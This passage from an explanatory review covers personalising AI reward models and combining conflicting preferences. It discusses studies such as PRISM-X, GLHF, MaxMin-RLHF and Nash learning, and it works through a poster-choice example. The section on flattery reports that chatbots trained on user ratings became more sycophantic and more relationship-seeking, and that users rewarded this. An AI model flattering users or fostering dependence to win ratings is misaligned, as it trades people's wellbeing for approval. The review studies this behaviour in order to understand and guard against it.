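| 4 | 72% | 78% | 5% | 66% |

The anonymous version predicted users' choices well, and much better than a pooled model, which got between 50% and 55% right. But the robots trained on its rewards usually failed to do what the user wanted. With three tasks, the two versions predicted choices almost equally well, but robots trained with the anonymous version succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 80% for the other. A reward function can rank most recorded behaviour correctly and still train a robot badly, because training may lead the robot to behaviour that the comparisons didn't cover. Anyone who uses anonymous feedback to personalise an AI system should therefore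 test what the system does, as well as how well its reward model predicts choices.

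## Does modelling groups or individuals work better than pooling?

A developer might model differences between raters to predict their choices more accurately, or to give them replies that suit them better. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. For example, Kalra and colleagues' anonymous method predicted choices well, but the robots it trained mostly failed. Researchers usually test prediction because it takes less work. They hide some of each person's answers, fit the model to the rest, and count how many hidden answers it predicts correctly. To learn whether the replies suit people better, they have to build the system and let people use it. Both kinds of test should compare the model with a good pooled model.

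### What a group label adds

Groups of raters often differ on average, but it is a mistake, known as the ecological fallacy, to assume that a particular member shares the group's average view. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of comments in African-American English. White raters may call such comments toxic more often on average, but that doesn't mean every white rater does.

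A real difference between groups may not change a prediction. If women call a comment toxic 70% of the time and men 60%, "toxic" is the best guess for everybody, so knowing the rater's gender doesn't help. If the figures are 60% and 40%, using the rater's gender raises a model's accuracy only from 50% to 60%.

Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether group labels help when a model already has some of each rater's own answers. They used 111,780 judgements of whether online comments were toxic, made by 5,002 Americans who had each judged at least 20 comments. A language model processed the comments, and a separate final layer for each rater, trained only on that rater's answers, predicted the rater's judgements. The researchers then added a layer shared by all raters of the same gender, and did the same for age, education and sexual orientation.

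An extra layer might help merely because it adds parameters to the model. To check this, the researchers also assigned raters to groups at random, keeping group sizes the same. The table gives some of the results as F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and here weight the toxic and non-toxic categories equally.

| Raters | No group layer | Real groups | Shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
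| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Non-binary people (23 raters) | 56.3 | 56.8 | 58.0 |
| Aged 18–24 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 60.5 |

None of the differences between the models was statistically significant. Predictions for the youngest raters improved by a point, but they improved just as much when the groups were shuffled, so the raters' age can't be the reason.

Group labels could still be useful. Each rater's own layer learned from about 17 answers, which may already have revealed whatever the label would have added. In partial pooling, too, a group average helps most with someone who hasn't answered anything yet. Orlikowski and colleagues also expect labels to matter more when the comments are about the groups themselves, such as homophobic comments judged by gay and straight raters. Their experiment had no pooled model that learned from all the raters together, so it doesn't show whether the 5,002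 personal layers worked better than pooling.

The follow-up, *Beyond Demographics* (2025), used large language models instead of a small one with special layers. Fine-tuning them with raters' gender, age, race and education again did not significantly improve predictions for individuals. Fine-tuning with individuals' own annotations did help, by what the paper calls a relatively large margin.

### Training a model on each group

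A developer could also train a separate model on each group's answers. Agis Lerner, Ash and colleagues tried this in *Whose Preferences?* (2024), using judgements about fairness in content moderation. They showed each of 1,000 online workers 20 pairs of similar, often offensive comments that mentioned different groups, such as two religions. The workers said whether it would be unfair to delete one comment and keep the other, and guessed what the average American would say. The pairs came from the 1,500 that had divided earlier raters most.

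Some groups differed. Workers with only a high-school education were less likely than graduates to accept unequal treatment, with an odds ratio of 0.79. If half of the graduates accepted it, about 44% of the high-school group would.

The models, however, learned to predict the workers' guesses about the average American, because most of the older data needed for training contained only such guesses. Differences between groups in these guesses can be the reverse of the differences in their own opinions. Workers aged 38 or over were less likely than younger workers to accept unequal treatment themselves (odds ratio 0.85), but more likely to think the average American would (1.27).

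A model trained on one group's answers often wasn't the best at predicting that group. Women's answers were predicted with 62.0% accuracy by models trained on women and 62.7% by models trained on men. (Accuracy is averaged over the two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%.) For workers aged 38 or over, models trained on younger people's answers reached 62.9%, compared with 59.1% for models trained on the older group's own answers. White workers were an exception. Models trained on their own answers reached 66.5%, compared with 58.1% for models trained on non-white workers' answers.

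Agis Lerner and colleagues then let the group models vote on each pair. They compared this ensemble with a single model trained on everyone's answers, for 24 combinations of gender, race, age and politics. The ensemble was significantly more accurate for nine combinations, and the single model for none. Among the broader groups, accuracy rose from 62.2% to 66.1% for women and from 56.5% to 60.5% for non-white workers, but didn't rise for workers under 38.

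The researchers suggest that the ensemble helps because it gives small groups as much say as large ones. But a vote among several models usually cancels some of their separate errors, which could raise accuracy even if every group had the same opinions. An ensemble trained on shuffled groups would have separated the two explanations. Some of the combinations are also tiny. The largest gain, from 44.7% to 54.8%, was for non-white Republican women aged 38 or over, and the data contained only five of them. The ensemble gives everyone the same verdict on each pair, so it is still a form of pooling, with equal weight for each group instead of each answer.

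### What a person's own answers add

If group labels add little, a person's own history might add more. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, tested this on 1,396 people from the PRISM dataset, who had rated 29,347 chatbot replies. Their pooled model used features of each reply, such as its length, its formatting and how closely it matched the prompt. It ordered 65.8% of reply pairs as the person's ratings implied. The researchers then added one kind of personal information at a time.

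| Change to the pooled model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Written feedback from the person's other conversations, such as requests for shorter replies | +0.13 |
| Which chatbots the person had liked in other conversations | +0.13 |
| Similarity of the reply to the person's written wishes for an AI system | +0.06 |
| Personal weights for length, formatting and other features | −0.02 |
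| The person's stated priorities, such as safety or creativity, combined with features of the reply | −0.23 |
| Demographics and experience with chatbots | −0.55 |
| No personal information, but a more flexible pooled model | +1.11 |

A gain of 0.13 percentage points is about one more correct pair in 770. Written feedback was the only type of personal information whose gain was distinguishable from zero, and the researchers made a dozen comparisons without correcting for multiple testing. Improving the pooled model produced a gain more than eight times as large.

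The same study found good evidence that people differ in how strongly their ratings depend on length. Chen and colleagues estimated this weight for each person. The average was 0.23 on their scale, and the stable differences between people had a standard deviation of 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, only about 9% of people would prefer the shorter of two otherwise similar replies. Most of the variation is in how much people like longer replies, so knowing a person's weight rarely reverses a prediction.

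The weights were also very hard to estimate for individuals. Participants had a median of six conversations, and weights estimated from half of a person's conversations correlated at only 0.02 with weights estimated from the other half. In simulations where people differed as much as the study's estimates imply, the correlations were similarly low, between 0.006 and 0.044. Such a low correlation is therefore expected with short histories, even though the differences are real.

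More answers per person unexpectedly didn't help in a test by Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. Their model resembles LoRe, which gives each person a few weights on shared scoring functions. Like Xu and colleagues' model, it has a part that everyone shares and a deviation for each person. The weights may be negative, so one person can like what another dislikes. Setting every deviation to zero turns the model into a pooled one, and any loss of accuracy shows how much the deviations contributed.

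The researchers fitted the model to 200 people from the Community Alignment dataset, who had a median of 225 pairs of replies each. A pretrained reward model predicted 64% of choices, and the new model predicted about 67%. Removing the deviations changed the new model's accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The deviations also didn't help predict the choices of the 37 people who had supplied at least 250 pairs. On both PRISM and Community Alignment, a person's own weights predicted their choices about as well as another random person's weights did.

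Eldagla and colleagues checked that their method could detect personal preferences, since one that couldn't would give the same result. They invented 60 people with known and often opposite tastes. A single set of weights predicted 52% of these people's choices, and personal weights predicted 91%. They also planted an artificial preference in the real PRISM data, with half of the users favouring a quality and half disliking it, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method can find strong, opposed preferences with as little data as PRISM has. It might miss weaker ones, or ones that the underlying language model doesn't represent in a suitable form.

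The project also found a bug in LoRe's published code, which passed the chosen reply to the model as ordinary text but the rejected one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks. The model could therefore distinguish the two by punctuation. Correcting this lowered accuracy from about 98% to about 59%. On the corrected Community Alignment data, LoRe fitted 99.5% of the choices it had trained on but predicted only 61% of new ones, fewer than the pretrained reward model did.

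Neither study measures how much a perfect personal model could gain over a pooled one. If a pooled model predicts 65% of choices, everyone might share the same preferences and choose against them 35% of the time, so a personal model would gain nothing. Or people might pick their real favourite 80% of the time, with the crowd's favourite matching their own in three-quarters of pairs. The pooled model would again be right 65% of the time (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2), but a perfect personal model would be right 80% of the time. Only asking people the same question more than once could distinguish the two cases.

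These null results may differ from those in *Beyond Demographics*, where individuals' own answers helped a lot, because the tasks were different. That paper concerned ratings of single texts, while the models here had to predict which of two replies someone preferred. A model can learn from a few answers how strict a rater is, which helps it predict ratings but not the order of two replies. Chen and colleagues' results support this explanation, since personal weights slightly improved predictions of the ratings but not of their order.

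### A benchmark for personal preferences

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is meant to be a test that a pooled model fails. It contains 2,830 questions from different users, each with a list of points the user would want an answer to cover. For each question, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one reply that covered the points and one that avoided them. Human annotators rated how well the replies met the user's wishes, giving those that covered the points an average of about 4.9 out of 5 and those that avoided them about 1.5.

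The best reward model, Gemini 3 Flash, picked the right reply 75.94% of the time in its best subject area, with no information about the user. If the replies had differed only in personal taste, it should have scored about 50%. Ma and colleagues attribute the higher figure to an overlap between what individuals want and what people generally want. Annotators also rated the rejected replies as less helpful by ordinary standards (4.3 to 4.6, against 4.9 to 5.0 for the preferred replies), which fits this explanation. A score of 76% on this benchmark therefore can't be read as a measure of how well a model understands individuals.

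Adding the user's past questions to the prompt lowered accuracy. The reward models had never been trained to use such histories, so the drop may be due more to their training than to the value of the information. When a second model turned the history into a list of points the user probably wanted, accuracy recovered and often rose above the level without a history. With the true list, accuracy was nearly perfect. The hard part is therefore inferring what someone wants from their past questions.

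Reward models built for personalisation did no better. VPL, which infers a person's position from their choices, scored 58% to 67%. PAL, which describes people as mixtures of prototypes, scored 49% to 51%, about the same as guessing. Both methods are designed to learn from several answers by the same person, but each user in the benchmark supplied only one question, so this was a harsh test.

Ma and colleagues also examined whether reward models that score well on the benchmark lead to better replies. They used six reward models to pick the best of 16 replies, and an AI judge scored the picks against the users' lists. The correlation between the reward models' ranking on the benchmark and their ranking by the judge's scores was 0.26. When they used the reward models for training instead, it was 0.37. Both correlations were higher than those for two earlier benchmarks, but with only six models,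 correlations this size could easily arise by chance.

### A blind test with real users

PRISM-X is the most direct test of whether personalising serves people better. Kirk and colleagues had trained models on the preferences that people gave for PRISM in 2023. In September 2025, they invited the same people back, and 530 participants from 52 countries talked to four models without knowing which was which:

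- The base model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, as its developer Meta had released it.
- The pooled model was the base model after further training, by direct preference optimisation, on everyone's PRISM preferences.
- The personal model had the same kind of training, but also learned a short code for each participant, made up of ten lists of numbers placed before the prompt. As in LoRe, each code was a weighted mix of components that all users shared.
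- The prompted model had no further training. It received a written description of the participant, either demographic details alone or these together with a summary of the participant's preferences. Some participants got a version with 70 billion parameters.

Each participant held conversations about a topic of their choice, their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. They typed one opening message, saw four replies side by side, and chose the best. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, rated each conversation out of 100, and said how much they would pay for a weekly subscription. (They didn't actually have to pay.)

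| | Chosen after the first reply | Rating compared with base model | Weekly price compared with base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

People clearly preferred both models trained on PRISM to the base model, but the pooled model achieved three-quarters of the personal model's gain in ratings. The personal model was rated 1.5 points higher than the pooled model, a statistically significant difference. It was also people's first choice more often, but that difference fell just short of significance after correction for multiple tests. After a full conversation, there was no significant difference in how often people ranked each of the two models first.

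Longer replies account for some of these results. The two trained models wrote about 355 characters in their first reply, the base model 306 and the prompted model 262. After Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the personal model still beat the base model on all their main measures. The pooled model's advantage shrank a lot, and the prompted model's disadvantage in choices was no longer significant. They take this as a sign that the personal codes capture something besides a preference for long replies. However, the adjusted comparison is with the base model, so it doesn't show how much of the personal model's small lead over the pooled model would remain.

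The pooled model suited most participants better than the base model did, even though it was trained on people who want contradictory things. This suggests that their preferences have a lot in common. Kirk and colleagues offer another possible reason. A pooled model can learn to respond to cues in the prompt, and someone who asks about scripture probably wants a different kind of answer from someone who asks about tax law. If participants returned to the same subjects in the same style, the pooled model was already adapting to them without being given their identities.

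The prompted model's failure is weaker evidence because Kirk and colleagues used small models and simple prompts. They expect prompting to work better with leading commercial systems, which is where companies use it. Their result mainly shows that adding a description of the user can make a small model worse. The type of description may matter, since average ratings were 52 with demographic details and 59 with the fuller profile, compared with 65 for the personal model.

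### Do simulated users agree with real ones?

Many tests of personalisation use simulated people, including the tests of LoRe, VPL, and Kim and Kim's method. Kirk and colleagues checked this practice by repeating their experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. GPT-4o received the participant's demographic details and written statements about their values and what they wanted from an AI system. In one version, it read the participant's real conversations and ranked the four models. In another, it held its own conversations before ranking the models.

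| Source of the prediction | Matches the participant's top-ranked model |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Simulated user with its own conversations | 32.3% |
| Simulated user reading the real conversations | 40.1% |
| Participant's own ratings in the same sitting | 68.8% |

The simulated users were much better at matching the crowd as a whole. The strengths of the four models estimated from simulated rankings had correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 with those estimated from real rankings. But four models are few to compare, and most of the agreement comes from the wide gap between the trained and untrained models. The simulated users who read the real conversations ranked the pooled model above the personal one, the opposite of the real users' order, and this is the comparison that matters most for testing personalisation.

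The simulations failed in other ways too. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the model listed first as best 44.9% of the time and the one listed last 7.2% of the time, although the order was random. Real participants showed only a slight bias towards one position. The simulated users resembled one another far more than real people did, especially when discussing emotional wellbeing. They tended to raise safe policy debates such as remote work, while some real participants raised abortion or the war in Gaza. They were also more flattering and wrote more polished messages, which changed how the chatbots replied.

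Kirk and colleagues note that newer simulators use better methods than giving GPT-4o a written profile. Still, if a personalisation method does well with simulated users, that may be because the researchers gave them simple, consistent differences. Real users' differences are harder to find, as Eldagla and colleagues also showed with planted preferences.

### One system for overlapping groups

In PRISM-X, the average participant gained little from the personal model. A small average gain can still matter if it goes to people whom pooling serves badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, aim to help such people with a single system that treats every group on a list nearly as well as the best fixed policy for that group would.

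If the groups don't overlap, a developer can simply train a separate policy for each. But a woman over 45 who works from home belongs to three groups, and she can receive only one reply. Training a policy for every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten groups allow up to 1,024 combinations, many with hardly any members.

Their method, groupwise learning from human feedback (GLHF), gives each group a "specialist". A specialist is a lottery, meaning a set of probabilities for serving each of the possible replies. The method works as follows:

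1. A user arrives, and the system notes which groups the user belongs to.
2. It mixes the lotteries of those groups' specialists into one. If two specialists have equal influence, and one serves reply A 70% of the time and the other 30%, the mixture serves it 50% of the time.
3. The user compares one pair of replies.
4. Every specialist for the user's groups shifts towards the reply that won. A specialist that looks better than the current mixture gains influence, and one that looks worse loses it.
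5. After training, a new user gets the average of the mixtures that the system would have served to someone with the same memberships at each step.

Each person supplies only one comparison, but it counts toward every group that person belongs to. Brodkey and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, no fixed lottery will have more than a small average advantage over the system's policy within any listed group. The data needed grow only with the logarithm of the number of groups, though covering small groups requires more people in total.

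The researchers tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 participants in the Great American Coffee Taste Test. The groups were women, people aged 45 or over, people with little coffee expertise, parents, people who work from home, and everyone together. The researchers generated one comparison per person from the ratings, trained the policies, and evaluated them on the ratings of people they had held back.

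They measured distortion, here the average utility of a group's best fixed lottery divided by the average utility that the group actually got. A value of 1 means that the system matches the best fixed lottery. For the worst-off group, the results were:

| Method | Distortion |
|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 |
| Each coffee a quarter of the time | 1.12 |
| The same method without groups | 1.25 |
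| Nash learning from human feedback, which serves everyone the same lottery | 1.28 |

The worst-off group would have got 28% more from its own best lottery than it did with Nash learning, but only 8% more than it did with GLHF. GLHF also had the lowest distortion for each of the other groups, so in this test no other group had to lose for the worst-off group to gain.

The two methods that ignored groups did worse for the worst-off group than serving coffee at random. They learned to favour what the majority liked, which some of the smaller groups didn't like. Random serving was hard to beat partly because the experiment kept every lottery fairly close to an even split, with no coffee having more than about a 73% chance of being served. When the researchers made the simulated comparisons very noisy, random serving did slightly better than GLHF.

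The result comes from a favourable case. Brodkey and colleagues, who call the study exploratory, chose the groups by judgement after looking at the data, and three of the five smaller groups had preferences that tended to run against the average. The ratios also depend on treating the lowest rating, 1 out of 5, as zero utility. Average utilities of 0.50 and 0.64 give a ratio of 1.28, but the equivalent ratings, 3.0 and 3.56, give a ratio of 1.19.

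Group labels helped here, although they had added nothing in Orlikowski and colleagues' experiment, where the model already had about 17 answers from each rater. The coffee system had no information about a new user except their groups, and some of those groups wanted different coffees. The ecological fallacy still applies, because the guarantee covers only a group's average. A woman who shares the majority's taste in coffee may get a mixture that suits her less well than the pooled one would.

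### Flattery, profiling and stereotypes

Chatbots that learn from people's ratings may learn to flatter them. Kirk and colleagues had another AI model score the conversations in PRISM-X on scales from 1 to 10. The two trained models scored 0.5 points higher than the others for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement and praise, and 0.6 points higher for seeking a relationship with the user. Participants gave higher ratings when models showed more of either trait. With length and other traits held constant, each extra point of sycophancy went with a rating 2.3 points higher. The researchers warn that these traits may harm people over time, for instance by making them emotionally dependent, although their experiment was too short to detect this.

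These increases are averages over the pooled and the personal model, so they are evidence against training on short-term ratings in general, not against personalising in particular. A personal model could plausibly produce larger increases by learning which users most enjoy flattery, but PRISM-X doesn't test this. A developer could guard against it by letting the personal part of a model control only harmless qualities such as length and formatting. This might lose little of the benefit of personalising, because Chen and colleagues found the largest stable differences between people in their preferences about length.

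Personalisation also requires information about people, who find some uses of it more acceptable than others. PRISM-X's participants gave an acceptability rating of 74 out of 100 to methods that use what they had deliberately told the system, such as their ratings or stated preferences, and 53 to methods that infer preferences from demographics, chat history or psychological traits. They saw chat history as useful but felt that its use reduced their control. Many still wanted personalised guidance, and the share who included it in their written wishes rose from 42% in 2023 to 50% in 2025. People who agree to return for a second study of chatbots may be more relaxed about their data than most, so the general public's ratings could be lower.

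Developers may lose little by respecting these wishes. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, the only personal information that clearly improved predictions was written feedback that people had chosen to give. Demographic details made predictions worse.

Using those details also risks stereotyping. A system that adapts to someone's age or gender guesses what they want from other people's answers, and the guess will often be wrong. The usual defence is that the group average is only a starting point, as in partial pooling, where the person's own answers soon override it. The specialists in GLHF can't be corrected this way because the system learns nothing about a user beyond their groups. A more cautious approach is to use group labels only to check how well the system serves each group, and not to choose replies. This check would have revealed that the pooled coffee policies served some groups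 worse than chance.

New users pose a different problem, because a system has to respond to them before it has data on their preferences. Eldagla and colleagues tried adapting their model to 60 people who weren't in its training data. With five comparisons from each person, the personal adjustment lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, because it mostly fitted random errors. With more comparisons the loss disappeared, but even with 50 the adjustment didn't improve accuracy. Kirk and colleagues' personal model can avoid the initial loss by giving unknown users a generic code, which amounts to pooling them until there is a reason to treat them individually.

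Daily users of a chatbot will eventually supply far more than 50 comparisons, and longer histories may reveal preferences that these studies were too small to find. Until then, it may be quicker to ask users what they prefer. Chen and colleagues found that people's requests for shorter or longer replies in earlier conversations predicted how much they cared about length, but their priorities among broad qualities such as safety and creativity did not. Chen and colleagues suggest asking users directly about length and other things they can see for themselves, then checking whether the answers predict later choices.

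## How should preferences be combined when one answer must serve everyone?

A council that prints one tourist poster can't give each resident a different one. An app's default setting and a chatbot's reply to a stranger raise the same problem. Suppose the council knows exactly how much every resident likes posters A, B and C, and that the residents form two groups:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
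| Majority (60% of residents) | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Minority (40%) | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Average utility | 6.0 | 6.4 | 5.0 |

The council has nothing left to learn about anyone's preferences, but it still has to choose a rule for combining them, and the rules disagree:

| Rule | Poster | Majority gets | Minority gets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority votes on pairs, or the Borda rule | A | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |
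| Highest average utility | B | 8 | 4 | 6.4 |
| Best worst case | C | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Lottery in proportion to first choices | A 60%, C 40% | 8 | 2 | 5.6 |

Arrow's theorem isn't the obstacle here, because it concerns rules that use only rankings, and the council has utilities as well.

Developers apply a rule for combining preferences even if they never think about which one to use. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that training objectives act as voting rules even when their designers mean to stay neutral. An ordinary reward model ranks replies by their Borda scores, so it would favour A.

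### Adding up utilities

The simplest way to combine the groups is a weighted sum. Koyama and Igarashi's sketch of an objective with separate weights for men and women is an example. If the majority's utilities have weight w and the minority's have weight 1 − w, the posters score

A: 10w  B: 4 + 4w  C: 5.

A wins if w is above 2/3, C wins if w is below 1/4, and B wins in between. Weighting the groups by size gives w = 0.6, and weighting them equally gives w = 0.5, so the council would print B either way. If the majority were 70% of the town, weighting by size would select A.

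A weighted sum also requires a unit of utility to mean the same thing in both groups. If the majority's true utilities were 50% larger (15, 12 and 7.5), A would have the highest average, 9.0 against 8.8 for B. Both groups would still rank the posters exactly as before, so a vote would not reveal the difference.

One remedy is to rescale each person's utilities so that their favourite option is worth 1 and their least favourite 0. B then wins with an average of 0.68. But this assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. In the college-advice chatbot example, rescaling would erase the difference between the students who need the Pell Grant and those who find it a minor distraction, and the chatbot would leave the grant out.

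### Serving the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies the best-worst-case rule to language models. The method first sorts raters into groups and fits a reward model to each group, much as a mixture model does. Then, at each training step, it finds the group whose reward is lowest and adjusts the language model to raise that group's reward.

Chakraborty and colleagues motivate the method with what they call an impossibility result. It concerns the reward that a group loses when it gets a model trained on everybody's pooled preferences instead of a model trained for that group alone. They prove that this loss is at least a constant times

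ε × (1 − η),

where η is the group's share of the raters and ε measures how far its preferences stand out from those of other groups. The guaranteed loss is therefore largest for small groups with unusual preferences.

The theorem shows that one reward model can't fully satisfy everybody, but neither can any single policy when groups want opposite things. Max-min training would choose poster C, which leaves the majority 5 units below its favourite. Poster B leaves the majority 2 units below its favourite and the minority 1 unit below. A council that wanted to keep the largest loss small would print B. It would print C only if it wanted the lowest utility to be as high as possible.

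The second aim, max-min, requires comparing levels of utility between groups, not only differences. If the minority had 10 more units of utility whichever poster the council printed, the lowest utility would be 10 under A, 8 under B and 5 under C. Max-min would then choose A instead of C, although B would still have the highest average. Rescaling each group's utilities to run from 0 to 1 also changes the max-min choice, from C to B.

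Max-min also ignores how many people are in each group. If the minority were 1% of the town, the rule would still select C, and average utility would be 5.0 instead of the 9.9 that A would give. An egalitarian may accept that loss. But the result then depends heavily on how residents are grouped, since a council that divides them finely enough will probably find, for any poster, a group that hates it.

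In a small experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2 on film reviews. Of the simulated raters, 80% preferred positive text and the rest preferred short text. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while the max-min version produced positive, short ones. The two preferences are compatible, so the experiment contained no conflict like the one over the posters.

In a larger test, GPT-4 played raters with differing preferences. A single reward model became worse at predicting the minority's choices as the minority shrank:

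| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

At 10:1, random guessing would have served the minority better. Chakraborty and colleagues then trained language models and had GPT-4 compare their replies with the original model's, using the standards of two opposed groups. The max-min model won 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60.0% by the other's. A model trained with a single reward won 55.1% and 45.1% when the data were skewed 10:1, and 56.0% and 52.0% when they were balanced. The balanced figures are the fairer comparison, because the max-min model's own raters seem to have been evenly split. Each percentage comes from about 50 prompts, so its margin of error is around 14 points.

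### Between the average and the worst case

A council doesn't have to choose between the average and the minimum, because one formula covers both and everything in between:

score = (1/α) × log(average of exp(α × utility)).

As α approaches 0, the score approaches the ordinary average. It approaches the lowest utility as α becomes very negative and the highest as α becomes very positive. For the posters, with groups weighted by size, C wins if α is below about −0.9, A wins if α is above about 0.04, and B wins in between. Choosing α means deciding how much extra weight the worse-off should get, and data about the residents' preferences cannot determine that.

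*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) compared four rules for combining groups' scores: the average, the minimum, the maximum and an adaptive rule that gives more weight to groups the model has served badly so far. In this federated system, each group's preference data stays on its own computers, and a central server receives only the group's scores. The groups were countries in the Pew Research Center's international surveys. A small language model had to predict what share of people would choose each answer to a question, or rank the answers by popularity.

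The choice of rule often made little difference. With one of the training rewards for the prediction task, the worst-served country's error was 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1 under all four rules. Srewa and colleagues' results don't consistently support their conclusion that the adaptive rule is best at protecting the worst-served country. For one version of the ranking task, their text gives the adaptive rule a worst-country score of 0.61, but their results table lists 0.61 as the average across countries. The table puts the worst country at 0.45, compared with 0.47 under plain averaging.

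The countries' answers may have been too similar for the rules to produce different results. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that their survey data may be easier to reconcile than most. The rules in the earlier table would also produce the same result if both groups of residents ranked the posters in the same order.

### Choosing by a game

Nash learning from human feedback needs only pairwise comparisons. It is based on a game in which two players each choose a lottery over the possible replies. Each player draws a reply from their lottery, and a randomly chosen rater picks the better one. The solution is a lottery that wins at least half the time against every other lottery. Voting theorists call this rule maximal lotteries.

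If one option beats every other by a majority, Nash learning always serves that option, so it would print poster A. In an even Condorcet cycle of three options, it gives each a third of the probability. It can also disagree with an ordinary reward model. In the example where three raters rank three replies A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, the reward model puts B first because all five raters prefer B to C. Nash learning picks A because it beats each of the others by three votes to two, and adding more copies of C would not change that.

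In practice, developers train a model to predict which of any two answers people would prefer, then train the chatbot to give answers that win these comparisons. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that, on summarising text, a Nash-trained model won 59.8% of comparisons with an RLHF-trained version of the same model. The drawback is that optimisation is harder, because the chatbot has to improve against an opponent that is also improving.

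According to *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026), the inventors of Nash learning expected it to produce more varied output than a reward model does. This is plausible where preferences form cycles. But in the town with the posters, the method produces the same output every time, and it is the minority's least favourite.

### How much average utility can a method lose?

A council that held votes without knowing anyone's utilities would print A, giving an average utility of 6.0. The highest possible average is 6.4, which is 1.07 times as large. A method's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take over all possible populations. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated the distortion of several ways of training chatbots.

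They put everyone's utilities between 0 and 1 and assume that each person follows the Bradley–Terry model, with a number β that measures how reliably people pick what they prefer. At β = 5, someone who values one reply at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. If each person supplies a single comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

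when there are many possible replies. This is 1.08 at β = 1, about 2.53 at β = 5 and 5.0 at β = 10. More reliable raters make the guarantee worse, because their errors reveal less about how strongly they feel.

To see why the limit exists, take β = 5. About 2.5% of users value one special reply at 1 and all the others at 0. Everybody else values the special reply at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. The small group nearly always picks the special reply. The rest barely care, and pick against it only 51.2% of the time. These tendencies cancel, so the special reply wins half its comparisons, as does every other reply. No method can tell from this data which reply is special, and yet its average utility is 2.53 times as high as any other's. (With several linked answers from each person, an elaborate method might find it, but Gölz and colleagues show that the limit still applies to many standard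 voting rules.)

Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee. Its lottery wins at least half its comparisons with any other, including the one with the highest average utility. A rater who values reply x at u and reply y at v prefers x with a probability that exceeds one half by at most

β × (u/4 − ℓv),

where 1/4 is the slope of the logistic curve at its centre and ℓ is the curve's average slope between 0 and β. Averaging this over raters and over draws from the two lotteries gives

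0 ≤ (Nash lottery's average utility)/4 − ℓ × (best average utility).

At β = 5, ℓ is about 0.099, so Nash learning achieves at least 39% of the best average utility, which is equivalent to a distortion of at most 2.53.

The proof for the Borda rule uses this kind of inequality twice, so the rule's guarantee is the square of the Nash figure, or 6.4 at β = 5. Borda's true distortion may be lower. But Gölz and colleagues prove that with at least three options, it is always higher than Nash learning's, and about twice as high or more when β is large.

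RLHF can do much worse when training has to keep the chatbot close to the original language model, as it usually does. Suppose that almost all comparisons involve reply c, which the original model hardly ever writes. Training can't make c common, but it can shift the chatbot freely between replies a and b. At β = 5, let the users be as follows:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.5% of users | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
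| 2.5% of users | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Option b beats c 3.1% of the time, and a beats c only 3.0% of the time. The reward model therefore scores b slightly higher, and training moves the chatbot to b, although a's average utility is almost eight times as high. In a similar example at β = 10, that ratio is about 500. Nash learning would pick a, because it compares a and b directly and a beats b 71% of the time.

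This failure occurs only when the replies being compared are very different from those the chatbot can write. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion can become when developers compare the chatbot's own replies. They also point out that leaderboards which rank chatbots with a Bradley–Terry model have the same problem. The top-ranked chatbot may be much less useful to the average user than one ranked below it, especially if the site compares some pairs far more often than others.

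Distortion describes the worst case, and outcomes for real populations may be better. Its guarantees also cover only the average for the whole population. Brodkey and colleagues tested this with synthetic ratings of six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", which Claude Haiku 4.5 generated by playing people of different ages and backgrounds. The group worst off under Nash learning would have got 36% more utility from the lottery that suited it best.

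### Giving each group its share

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object that RLHF and Nash learning are both all-or-nothing. If 50.1% of raters prefer one of two replies, an unrestricted chatbot gives that reply every time, and a shift of 0.2 percentage points reverses the outcome. They want each reply to appear roughly in proportion to the share of people who rank it first. The exact version of this rule is called random dictatorship because it amounts to picking one person at random and giving that person's favourite reply.

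Proportional shares make most sense when the same choice comes up many times. A chatbot that answers thousands of requests can give a 40% minority's favourite answer 40% of the time, but a council that draws lots to choose a single poster will completely disappoint one of the groups.

Even over many occasions, the proportional lottery can waste utility. In the poster example, it gives the majority an average utility of 8 and the minority 2. Always choosing poster B would give them 8 and 4, which is better for the minority and no worse for the majority. The lottery never selects B because it draws only from people's first choices, and B is nobody's first choice.

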